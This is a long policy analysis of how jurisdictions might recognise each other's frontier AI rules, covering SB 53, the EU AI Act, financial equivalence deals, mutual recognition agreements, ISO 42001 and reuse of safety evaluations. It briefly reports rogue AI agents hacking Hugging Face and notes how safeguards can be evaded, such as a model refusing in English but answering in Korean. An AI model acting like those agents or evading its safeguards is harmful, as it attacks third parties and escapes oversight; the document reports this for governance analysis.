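SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also lets developers meet this duty by following a federal rule that the Office has designated. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer tells the Office that it will use the designated rule, following that rule satisfies California's reporting requirement, even if the developer reports only to the federal government. Breaking the federal rule then also violates SB 53. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

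Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but designated guidance becomes binding on a developer that opts into it, because California can then punish a breach. There is little to designate so far because Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents.

New York has almost the same clause, but developers must send copies of their federal reports to the state when they file them, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's clause is harder to satisfy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Californian and New York clauses cover only incident reporting, while a federal standard qualifies in Illinois only if it also matches the state's rules on catastrophic risk and independent audits. However, Illinois's agency must designate a standard that qualifies, whereas California's may decline, according to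 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress passed a good reporting law that didn't require audits, California and New York could accept it, but Illinois could not, even for incident reports.

None of the three clauses covers foreign law. A legislature could add "or foreign", but a state agency would then have to judge how well another country's government works. The US Constitution leaves foreign affairs mostly to the federal government. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to let Oregon apply an inheritance law that had led its judges to assess whether communist governments respected property rights. A state would be legally safer comparing only the wording of foreign rules, but it would learn much less.

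### Substituted compliance in derivatives clearing

Financial regulators use *substituted compliance*, which lets a firm meet a domestic duty by obeying a comparable rule of another authority. The best-known case concerns derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US and the EU required traders to put many of these contracts through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and pays one if the other defaults. It collects collateral, called *margin*, from both to cover such payments.

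American clearing houses served European banks and European ones served American banks, so both sets of rules could apply to the same trade. The EU would recognise an American clearing house only if the European Commission found American regulation equivalent. Without recognition, European banks that used it would have had to hold much more capital. The talks took about three years, largely because the two sides' margin rules differed. European rules generally required enough margin to cover two days of price movements. American rules often required only one day's worth but calculated it separately for each customer, without letting one customer's gains offset another's losses.

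In February 2016 the Commission and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reached a deal. The Commission accepted the American method for customers' positions but made its decision conditional on clearing houses using the two-day standard for many of their member firms' own positions. It exempted American agricultural contracts from the conditions. In return, the CFTC let European clearing houses registered in the US meet many of its requirements by following EU rules. European banks could keep using clearing houses in Chicago, and neither side had to rewrite its main statute.

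The deal did not settle the matter permanently. In 2019 the EU passed a law that let its markets regulator directly supervise the foreign clearing houses that matter most to European financial stability. The CFTC's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, had objected that this reopened the 2016 deal. The same year, the Commission withdrew its equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its own rules and those countries had not done the same.

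AI regulators could copy the 2016 deal's conditions, which closed particular gaps without demanding identical laws. But comparing AI safety frameworks would be much harder. In the margin dispute, officials could calculate how much collateral each method would collect on the same trades. Nobody can yet calculate how many disasters each of two AI safety frameworks would prevent, so an AI regulator has to compare the duties they impose and guess at the outcomes.

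### What a decision would unlock

Adequacy decisions lift a restriction on sending personal data abroad. The AI Act has no such restriction, because American developers can sell models in the EU as soon as they meet its requirements. An adequacy decision for AI would therefore reduce those requirements. In the mildest version, the Commission would accept a document written for California in place of a European one. It could go further and treat compliance with a Californian duty as compliance with the matching European duty. If it also let California supervise that duty, the Commission would give up most of its control.

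Only the mildest version of adequacy seems possible today. Article 55 of the AI Act lets developers who do not follow the EU's code of practice show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The San Francisco company could submit its Californian framework as evidence for that assessment. The EU would have to amend the Act before the Commission could declare every developer under SB 53 compliant.

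An AI adequacy decision would probably face fewer legal challenges from individuals than a data adequacy decision. Max Schrems could challenge the data decisions on the United States because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects personal data, but the Charter contains no right to safe AI models. Fewer challenges would make an AI decision more stable, but would also weaken the only check that has ended a data adequacy decision.

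### SB 53 compared with the European rules

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in detail. The table leaves out incident reporting, where the deadlines differ.

| | SB 53 | Article 55 and the code | Equivalent? |
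| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed from 10²⁵; Commission can designate others | Only for models above 10²⁶ |
| Developers | Fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No revenue threshold | Only for large developers |
| Risks | Weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | Similar risks, plus harmful manipulation and others the developer identifies | Partly |
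| Framework | Developer describes its approach and must follow it | Developer sets risk limits and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | Partly |
| Outside testing | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Independent evaluators required, with exceptions | No |
| Model reports | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Detailed report to the AI Office; public summary where needed | No, but much of the content overlaps |
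| Security | Practices for protecting unreleased weights | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Nearly |
| Powers | Receive reports and sue for penalties | Demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

A decision could easily handle the differences in scope by covering only developers and models that SB 53 fully regulates. It would include the San Francisco company's main model but not a smaller one below California's threshold. It would also exclude a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because California requires the start-up to publish a basic report and to report incidents, but not to have a framework.

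Developers choose their own limits under both SB 53 and the code. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing weak limits and following them, whereas under the code the AI Office can question whether a limit is acceptable and use its powers under the Act if the answer does not satisfy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the Californian law on similar grounds and argues that an agency should be able to set and enforce standards.

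California's duty on outside testing is much weaker than the code's. A company could arguably satisfy California's text by writing that it relies on its own staff and explaining why. The code requires qualified independent evaluators unless the developer shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or searches for evaluators early and finds none. Illinois's yearly audit is not a substitute for independent evaluation, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and need not test the model.

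Security is the best candidate for equivalence. Under the code, the developer should state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. A Californian framework that named the same attackers and covered the company's data centres would serve the same purpose. European officials would still have to read each framework, because SB 53 does not require that much detail.

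EU and California law differ most in enforcement. The San Francisco company risks a fine of up to $60 million in the EU. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 60 separate violations to reach the same amount. SB 53 also gives no agency the power to test a model or order it off the market. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

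However, Europe's advantage lies partly in its written rules rather than in their enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that criticises the EU's most demanding duties for relying on developers' own declarations and calls for more capacity to check them. By then, the Commission had used the mildest of its powers, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. A fair assessment would compare what both authorities do in practice. Otherwise, the EU would repeat the double standard that American officials complain of in data protection.

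### Where a finding would be defensible

A finding of full equivalence would fail. The Commission would have to show that complying with SB 53 always achieves the result Article 55 aims for. Many large developers would achieve it, since Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code and do more than California requires. But the decision must also hold for the least careful company, which could comply with SB 53 without any outside test of its model.

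The Commission could soundly make a narrower decision to accept a company's Californian framework as its European one if the company added an annex, much as the 2016 deal added conditions on margin. The annex would cover harmful manipulation and any other risks the Californian text omits, state what level of risk the company considers unacceptable, and include the passages redacted from the public version. The company would still need independent evaluators, and the Commission would keep its powers to inspect and fine.

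This would save the San Francisco company little money. The company would maintain one framework with an annex instead of two frameworks, but it would run the same tests and employ much the same staff. It would gain more in consistency, because a change to the framework would reach both authorities at once and the company would be less likely to promise them different things.

California would have trouble making the same finding about Europe, because no European filing replaces the summaries of internal-use risks that companies send the state, usually every three months. Under the European code, companies give the AI Office more detail but can leave more of it unpublished. If a company followed only European rules, Californians could therefore learn less than their own law entitles them to know.

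### How AI differs from personal data

Europe can protect personal data from a weak foreign law by keeping the data at home. Refusing to find a country's AI safety law adequate would keep its models off the European market, but criminals abroad could still use them against European targets. A developer's own systems could also still cause harm. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, pointed to rogue OpenAI agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and warned that such incidents often cross borders.

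Foreign rules on research and internal use matter to Europeans even when the model isn't sold in Europe. An assessment limited to products on the European market would miss these rules. California's reports on internal use are useful here, but the statute lets the state forward incident reports only to American bodies and has no provision for sending either kind of report abroad.

AI laws also change faster than adequacy decisions are reviewed. As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required yearly audits. Cooley reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. If the Commission had assessed the law over the winter, it would have based its finding on duties that no longer existed by spring. Technical thresholds also become outdated, because more efficient training can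 produce a frontier model with fewer operations. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. A review every four years, the longest interval the GDPR allows, would be far too slow.

The United States is a further difficulty because it has few binding federal rules to assess. Governor Gavin Newsom justified SB 53 partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An EU data adequacy decision can cover a single territory, so an AI adequacy decision could in principle cover California. But Congress could override the state's law at any time, and the pending FRONTIER Act might do so. The EU would need a clause ending its decision automatically if the law were overridden.

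A private body might fill part of the gap. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three companies were planning an authority modelled on FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. FINRA's rules have force because federal law makes most brokers join and a federal agency supervises FINRA. Without similar backing, a developer could leave the AI authority when its rules became inconvenient, so the EU would be assessing a voluntary commitment.

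### Certifying whole countries

If ten countries all wanted to assess each other's AI laws, they would need 90 decisions. An international body could instead assess each country once, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries based on how well they oversee their developers, rather than certifying companies or models. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include any AI from an uncertified country.

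Aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet the minimum standards. ICAO cannot ground an airline, so individual states put pressure on countries that fall short. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

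Shipping shows what can go wrong when countries rely on each other's safety certificates. The country where a ship is registered certifies it as safe, but owners can choose a country with light supervision. Port authorities therefore inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones, even if they are certified. AI developers cannot change countries as easily as shipowners can change registries, because their staff and data centres are hard to relocate. Even so, a certified country would need the power to test a model from another certified country when it had reason to doubt the model's safety.

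The import ban is the least convincing part of the proposal. Customs officers can tell which country an aircraft comes from, but not whether an engineer used an American coding model to design a pump. If the United States were uncertified, the ban would cover a growing share of world trade as more companies use AI.

Advanced chips are easier to control because many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers each, so governments have few companies to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries without a certified system of frontier regulation should not be able to import these chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would make much less sense if progress stopped depending so heavily on computing power. The plan also works poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government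 already controls their export.

### The proposals of 2026

Governments have begun to discuss an international body, but none of their plans goes as far as certification. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had joined by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, had not. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026) reports that the US was rejecting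 any push to regulate AI at the time.

Fewer governments signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, but several American companies did. The signatories were nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. It also refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" could allow one government to accept another's standards, though the declaration does not explain how. A shared format would at least make it easier to compare what different countries' rules achieve.

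Canada wants a permanent Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he told reporters that governments needed to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members, but they review how well each member implements agreed standards. A similar body for AI could produce the evidence for equivalence decisions and leave the decisions to governments.

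Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact would have a better membership than the September statement, but demanding terms are also less likely.

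China supports a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed an agreement to establish it (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). If that organisation and a Western one both certified countries, a developer might again need two sets of approvals. A peer-review board that both groups could join would be less ambitious than Trager and colleagues' plan but seems more realistic for the next few years.

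### Sovereignty, leverage and lock-in

Governments dislike foreign officials grading their laws, and American officials would dislike it more than most, but an equivalence decision imposes no obligations on the country it assesses. If the EU refused to accept SB 53, California could leave its law unchanged and its developers would continue to follow both SB 53 and the EU's rules. Europeans have a stronger sovereignty objection, because if the EU accepted SB 53, they would rely on a law that California can weaken without consulting them. The EU can limit that risk by keeping its power to test models sold in Europe, as in the narrow decision described above.

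Equivalence also gives large markets a bargaining tool. In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent for one year and tied any extension to progress on a broader treaty with Switzerland. After the talks stalled, it let the recognition lapse in June 2019, although Swiss financial rules had not worsened. In AI, the EU could also come under pressure itself if Washington threatened tariffs unless the Commission accepted American rules. Published criteria for each duty would make a political favour easier to spot, but would not prevent one. The Commission can withdraw equivalence when rules diverge, as it did for five countries' credit rating agency rules in 2019, though none of those countries could threaten the EU as the United States can.

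The last objection is that an equivalence finding could discourage the EU from raising weak standards, because doing so might invalidate the finding and anger the developers that relied on it. The Commission could reduce this problem by letting each decision expire after a year, or sooner if either side changed the duty in question. SB 53 already requires California to revoke a designation when the conditions no longer hold. Such short terms would be very disruptive in data protection, where companies build servers and contracts around a decision, but an AI developer whose equivalence lapsed would mostly have to expand its annex into a full European framework, which it could do in weeks.

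## Mutual recognition of product rules and certificates

The European Commission can make or withdraw an equivalence finding on its own, but *mutual recognition* requires an agreement under which states accept each other's rules, tests or certificates as sufficient.

Governments use the term "mutual recognition" for two different arrangements. Under the first, a product that is lawful in one country is also lawful in the other, even if their rules differ. An Australian shop can sell a ladder that meets only New Zealand's standards. Under the second, each country keeps its own rules but lets laboratories abroad certify that products meet them. A European radio sold in the United States has to meet American rules, but a laboratory in Munich can test it.

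### When a product lawful abroad is lawful at home

In 1976 Rewe, a German supermarket group, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25%. In 1979 the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled that Germany could not keep the liqueur out (*Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein*, Case 120/78, usually called *Cassis de Dijon*).

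The Court accepted that each member state could regulate alcohol while the Community had no common rules. But a state could apply its rule to products lawfully made and sold elsewhere in the Community only if the rule was necessary for an important public interest, such as tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany argued that weak drinks get people used to alcohol. The Court answered that German shops already sold many weak drinks and that people often dilute strong ones. Germany also argued that weaker liqueurs had an unfair price advantage because alcohol was heavily taxed, and the Court replied that a label showing the strength would be enough.

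Germany's broader objection was that the most lenient country would set the standard for all the others, perhaps without their knowledge. The public-interest exceptions are the main protection against this. As Snell explains in *Cassis de Dijon and the Principle of Mutual Recognition* (2025), the Court let France keep out German woodworking machines in 1986 (188/84). French rules required machines to protect workers from their own mistakes, while German machines were designed for trained operators. The European Commission pointed out that the German machines caused no more accidents. The Court replied that those figures came from a country where operators had the training, and might not hold in France.

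The exceptions also make the principle hard to use. Snell cites the economist Jacques Pelkmans, who found that companies often do not know the case law and that officials tend to insist on local rules. Many companies therefore change their products or do not export them.

Germany's objection is much stronger for AI models than for liqueur. A label protects a drinker who reads it, but it doesn't protect a hospital from an attacker who uses a model. If the EU agreed to admit any model lawful in California, it would have to accept California's weaker rules on outside testing. If it kept an exception for public safety, it could still block the models that worried it most, and developers would gain little certainty.

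Australia and New Zealand have gone further than the EU. Their arrangement took effect in 1998 and extended a scheme that the Australian states had used among themselves since 1993, according to the *Users' Guide to the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement* from MBIE, a New Zealand ministry. Under Australia's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Act 1997*, anyone may sell goods in Australia that are lawful to sell in New Zealand, without prior approval and without meeting Australian rules on their composition, performance, labelling or inspection. Australian rules on how shops sell goods, such as age limits for buyers, still apply. MBIE's *Information for New Zealand Policy Advisors* attributes this openness to the two countries' high level of trust in the results of each other's regulation.

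The arrangement also lets any of the ten participating governments (the two national ones, six Australian states and two territories) exempt a kind of goods for up to 12 months, mainly to protect health, safety or the environment. Two-thirds of them must agree to extend the exemption for up to another year, and all ten must normally agree to make one permanent. Some products never fitted the scheme and were given special exemptions, which governments had to renew every year. The Productivity Commission's *Mutual Recognition Schemes* lists those in place in 2009 as hazardous substances, medicines, road vehicles, gas appliances and radio devices. So even two countries that trust each other this much kept many of the more dangerous products outside the scheme.

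The Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement covers goods, so it probably does not apply to a chatbot used online. Extending it to AI models would create a loophole, because the arrangement also covers goods imported into New Zealand. If only Australia required a safety test, an American developer could release its model in New Zealand first and then offer it in Australia untested. Australia could exempt AI models for 12 months, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

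### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) is the leading example of recognising foreign test houses. Each side picks *conformity assessment bodies*, which are laboratories and certifiers on its own territory that can check products against the other side's rules. A joint committee lists them, and the importing side then accepts their results, though neither side has to accept the other's standards. If one side disputes a laboratory's competence and the committee cannot agree, that side can have the laboratory suspended within weeks.

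The agreement covers six sectors, with very different results.

| Sector | What each side agreed to accept | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecommunications equipment | Test reports and certificates | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (electrical interference) | Test reports and certificates | In operation |
| Recreational boats | Certificates | In operation |
| Electrical safety | European certification for American workplaces; American test reports in European disputes | EU suspended it in 2003 |
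| Medicines | Reports of factory inspections | Failed at first; rebuilt from 2017 |
| Medical devices | Reports on manufacturers' quality systems and on devices before sale | Never fully in operation |

NIST, the American standards institute, still handles the American side of the first two sectors. The Federal Register (1998) describes what the medical-device annex covered. That annex failed, and its failure is more relevant to AI because software that helps diagnose patients usually counts as a medical device.

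### Why the electrical-safety annex failed

In the EU, manufacturers may test ordinary electrical equipment themselves and declare that it meets the rules. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment used at work, and OSHA checks these laboratories itself. Under the annex, European laboratories could join OSHA's list of recognized laboratories, and OSHA would rely on European authorities to inspect them on site. American manufacturers gained little in return, since they could already declare that their own products met EU rules.

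The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003) suspended the EU's obligations under the annex. Its main reasons were that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories and lacked the legal arrangements for OSHA to rely on European site inspections. This is the EU's account, but the annex supports part of it. The annex required OSHA to rely on European inspections, but committed the agency only to "consider" the changes to American law that the agreement needed.

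In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity. OSHA refused two years later in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law requires OSHA to give workers "a high degree of protection", and OSHA found no valid statistics showing that self-declaration would provide it. Self-declaration also depends on a regulator being able to recall or ban unsafe products, and OSHA had concluded earlier that it lacked the authority and resources to do this. It stressed that it was not calling the European system deficient. Orgalim, a trade association for European engineering companies, asks in its *Position Paper EU-US MRA* (2023) for a new agreement that would let OSHA recognise European laboratories.

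### How the medicines annex was rebuilt

The 1998 annex on medicines was meant to spare factories from double inspections, but the US and the EU never fully implemented it, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). FDA and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong safety record.

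Congress removed one obstacle in 2012 by allowing the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits of national medicines inspectorates. The auditors used 78 indicators based on a checklist from an international network of more than 50 regulators, including the FDA. The FDA then made its own assessment of each inspectorate, reading the inspectorate's conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports. According to *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership* in American Pharmaceutical Review, American officials also watched every inspectorate inspect a factory.

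The two sides replaced the annex in 2017, and the EU approved the FDA's own inspections that summer. The FDA began by recognising eight countries, including France, Italy and the United Kingdom (Pharmacy Times' *FDA Takes Step Toward Additional Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Inspections* lists them all). RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* explains that, under the new text, the agreement could end if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognised the last of the 28 on 11 July, 21 years after the original signing. Companies importing American-made medicines into the EU could then stop retesting them, Brennan reported in *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2019). By May 2023 the FDA had also assessed 16 European authorities for animal medicines.

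Each side can still inspect any factory itself, and neither has to copy the other's penalties. The FDA also does not require foreign inspectors to use procedures identical to its own.

### Conditions for success

The medicines annex worked the second time largely because the FDA could check European inspectors before relying on them. Under the electrical-safety annex, OSHA was to rely on inspections by authorities it had not assessed in this way. Confidence in the other side's supervisors seems to matter more than similar wording in the two laws. Regulators build that confidence slowly, by watching each other work, and an agreement between governments does not replace this process.

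The two sides must also be trying to achieve the same thing. American and European medicines inspectors look for the same faults in a factory. The French and German rules on woodworking machines both aimed to prevent injuries, but they made different assumptions about who would use the machines, and this difference was enough to block recognition.

A mutual recognition agreement is useful only if the rules it covers stay the same for long enough. In 1999 the EU let makers of most telephone equipment declare their own products compliant, so many American companies no longer needed the telecommunications annex that had taken effect months earlier. Changes in the law also give governments leverage like that which the EU used over Swiss stock exchanges. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland because the treaty talks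 had failed, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market.

Governments are more willing to join a mutual recognition agreement if they can suspend their duties under it. The 1998 agreement lets either side remove an unsafe product immediately, as long as it gives reasons within 15 days. Either side can also suspend its duties in one sector while keeping those in the others, so the boat and radio annexes stayed in force despite the dispute over electrical safety.

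### Article 39 and the missing standards

EU member states authorise *notified bodies*, which are mostly private organisations, to certify products under EU law. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows bodies from another country to do the same work under the Act if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under such an agreement, a certifier in Toronto could check a Canadian company's product against European law.

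No agreement appears to use Article 39 of the EU AI Act yet. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with countries including Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but they cover products such as machinery and radios, and none seems to have a chapter on AI. Governments have had little reason to hurry since the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

Foreign certifiers would also need precise requirements to certify against. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example, without giving a number. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and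 CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

Without the standards, two certifiers could interpret the same sentence of the Act differently. European authorities could correct a notified body in Lyon fairly easily, but they would have to go through the Canadian government to correct one in Toronto.

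### What the WTO requires

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage both forms of recognition. Under Article 2.7 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's technical rules as equivalent if they are satisfied that those rules fulfil the members' own objectives. Under Article 6, members should accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. The article also encourages them to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks.

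These duties are weak because the importing country decides whether it is satisfied. A government that refused to consider a foreign rule might break Article 2.7, but one that studied the rule and rejected it for stated reasons probably would not. No country appears to have won a WTO case that forced another to accept its rules as equivalent. The agreement also covers only goods, not services, so it applies to a hospital scanner that contains AI but probably not to a chatbot that runs in Oregon and answers users in Munich. A separate WTO agreement on services allows members to recognise each other's standards and certificates but does not require them to.

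### Medical software is easier to certify than a frontier model

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. A certifier can run it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count the tumours it misses. The software has one purpose, and the company has to tell the certifier about major changes. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already use the results of one audit of a manufacturer's quality system, though each still decides for itself whether to allow a device on the market.

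European law already requires an outside certificate for most software of this kind. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats such software as high-risk and adds its requirements to the notified body's existing assessment. An agreement under Article 39 could therefore save the Toronto company money. It would not help developers of most other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, because they assess themselves and have no European certifier to replace with a foreign one. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, but even their developers can avoid an outside assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards.

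Mutual recognition can still fail for medical software for the same reason it did for the woodworking machines. A program that misses one tumour in 20 may be safe where a radiologist checks every scan but dangerous where nobody does. It may also do worse on patients who differ from those it was tested on. A recognition agreement would have to state who may use the software and on whom, and each country would still have to enforce those limits.

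Frontier models fit this system badly. Their developers answer directly to the AI Office, and no notified body certifies the models, so a foreign body authorised under Article 39 has no certificate to issue for them. If the EU created one, the certifier would need a test of whether a model is acceptably safe across millions of uses, and no such test exists. Government institutes test some frontier models for particular dangers, but their findings are not certificates of compliance.

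The AI market also changes too fast for the methods that worked in medicine. The FDA took about five years to assess 28 inspectorates, but what makes a factory clean and reliable changed little in that time. If a regulator took five years to assess foreign AI supervisors, its findings would describe how they tested models that had long since been withdrawn. Many countries also have little to assess yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance, the skills a foreign regulator would have to trust.

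### Agreeing on technical standards first

Some researchers want governments to agree on technical standards before recognising each other's laws. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that laws should define acceptable behaviour, while shared standards should define how a company proves that it complies. They propose a "nutrition label" for AI systems, a machine-readable file that reports bias, energy use and the origin of training data in a fixed format. Each government could then apply its own limits to the same figures. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues more broadly that if a system meets strong safety standards from an inclusive body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), other countries should recognise its certificate.

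Shared standards make mutual recognition easier and allow it to go further, but recognition can sometimes come first. American and European medicines inspectors shared a checklist before they relied on each other. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's certificates for some ship equipment, including life-saving gear, because both based their rules on the same international conventions. But the radio annex worked even though the two sides had different rules, because laboratories can learn both sets.

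Wasi and colleagues also suggest that governments could spread standards without a treaty by requiring the labels when they buy AI systems, much as the US government pushed its suppliers to list the components of their software. This could work quickly, because governments are large customers. But the proposed label would do little for frontier safety, because regulators could not learn from its three core measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A common format for tests of these abilities would be more useful, but developers would have to agree on the tests first.

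### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

The most widely used AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. A private certifier checks that it does so.

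A chain of checks makes the certificate credible abroad. In each country, an *accreditation body* examines whether certifiers are competent and independent. Accreditation bodies also review each other and agree to treat each other's work as reliable, under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum. A customer in Seoul can therefore give some weight to a certificate from a Florida firm that neither the customer nor the Korean government has inspected. The arrangement binds only accreditation bodies, so a regulator can still ignore the certificate.

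The main objection is that a management certificate reveals little about a model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one. Such a certificate can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding and fixing weaknesses. A regulator could not have used it to predict whether someone would get past the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic released 17 months later. Wasi and colleagues concede a similar point about ISO 27001, an older information security standard. It governs how a company works, but AI rules must also govern what the product does, and a model may behave differently on requests that nobody tried during certification.

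The objection is right about safety, but the certificate can still be useful because several AI laws require good procedures as well as safe products. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to have internal governance practices that ensure they follow their safety frameworks. An auditor's report on those practices could spare a company from proving the same thing to each government separately. The match is still incomplete, because ISO 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, while the EU AI Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

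An informative safety certificate for a frontier model would have to list the version tested, the dangers the testers looked for, the safeguards that were switched on and the results. It would also have to expire when the developer significantly changed the model or its safeguards.

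## Mutual recognition of AI evaluations

American regulators can rely on a French inspection of a medicines factory because the factory's cleanliness does not depend on who buys its products. The results of a frontier model's safety test are harder to reuse because they depend heavily on how the testers worked. Before Korean officials accept a British finding that a model cannot plan a serious cyberattack, they need to know which version the British tested, how hard the testers tried and what they counted as success.

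### What has to match

A result carries over to another country only if six conditions are close enough in both places.

| Condition | How a mismatch misleads |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and safeguards | The tested version had a filter that the version on sale lacks |
| Tools and prompting effort | Testers tried once with a plain chatbot; an attacker tries 100 times with hacking software |
| Language | The model refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean |
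| Access | Testers could not switch off the filters to see what the model can do without them |
| Threat scenario | The test covered amateurs, but the other country fears foreign intelligence services |
| Pass mark | One government accepts a success rate that another thinks too dangerous |

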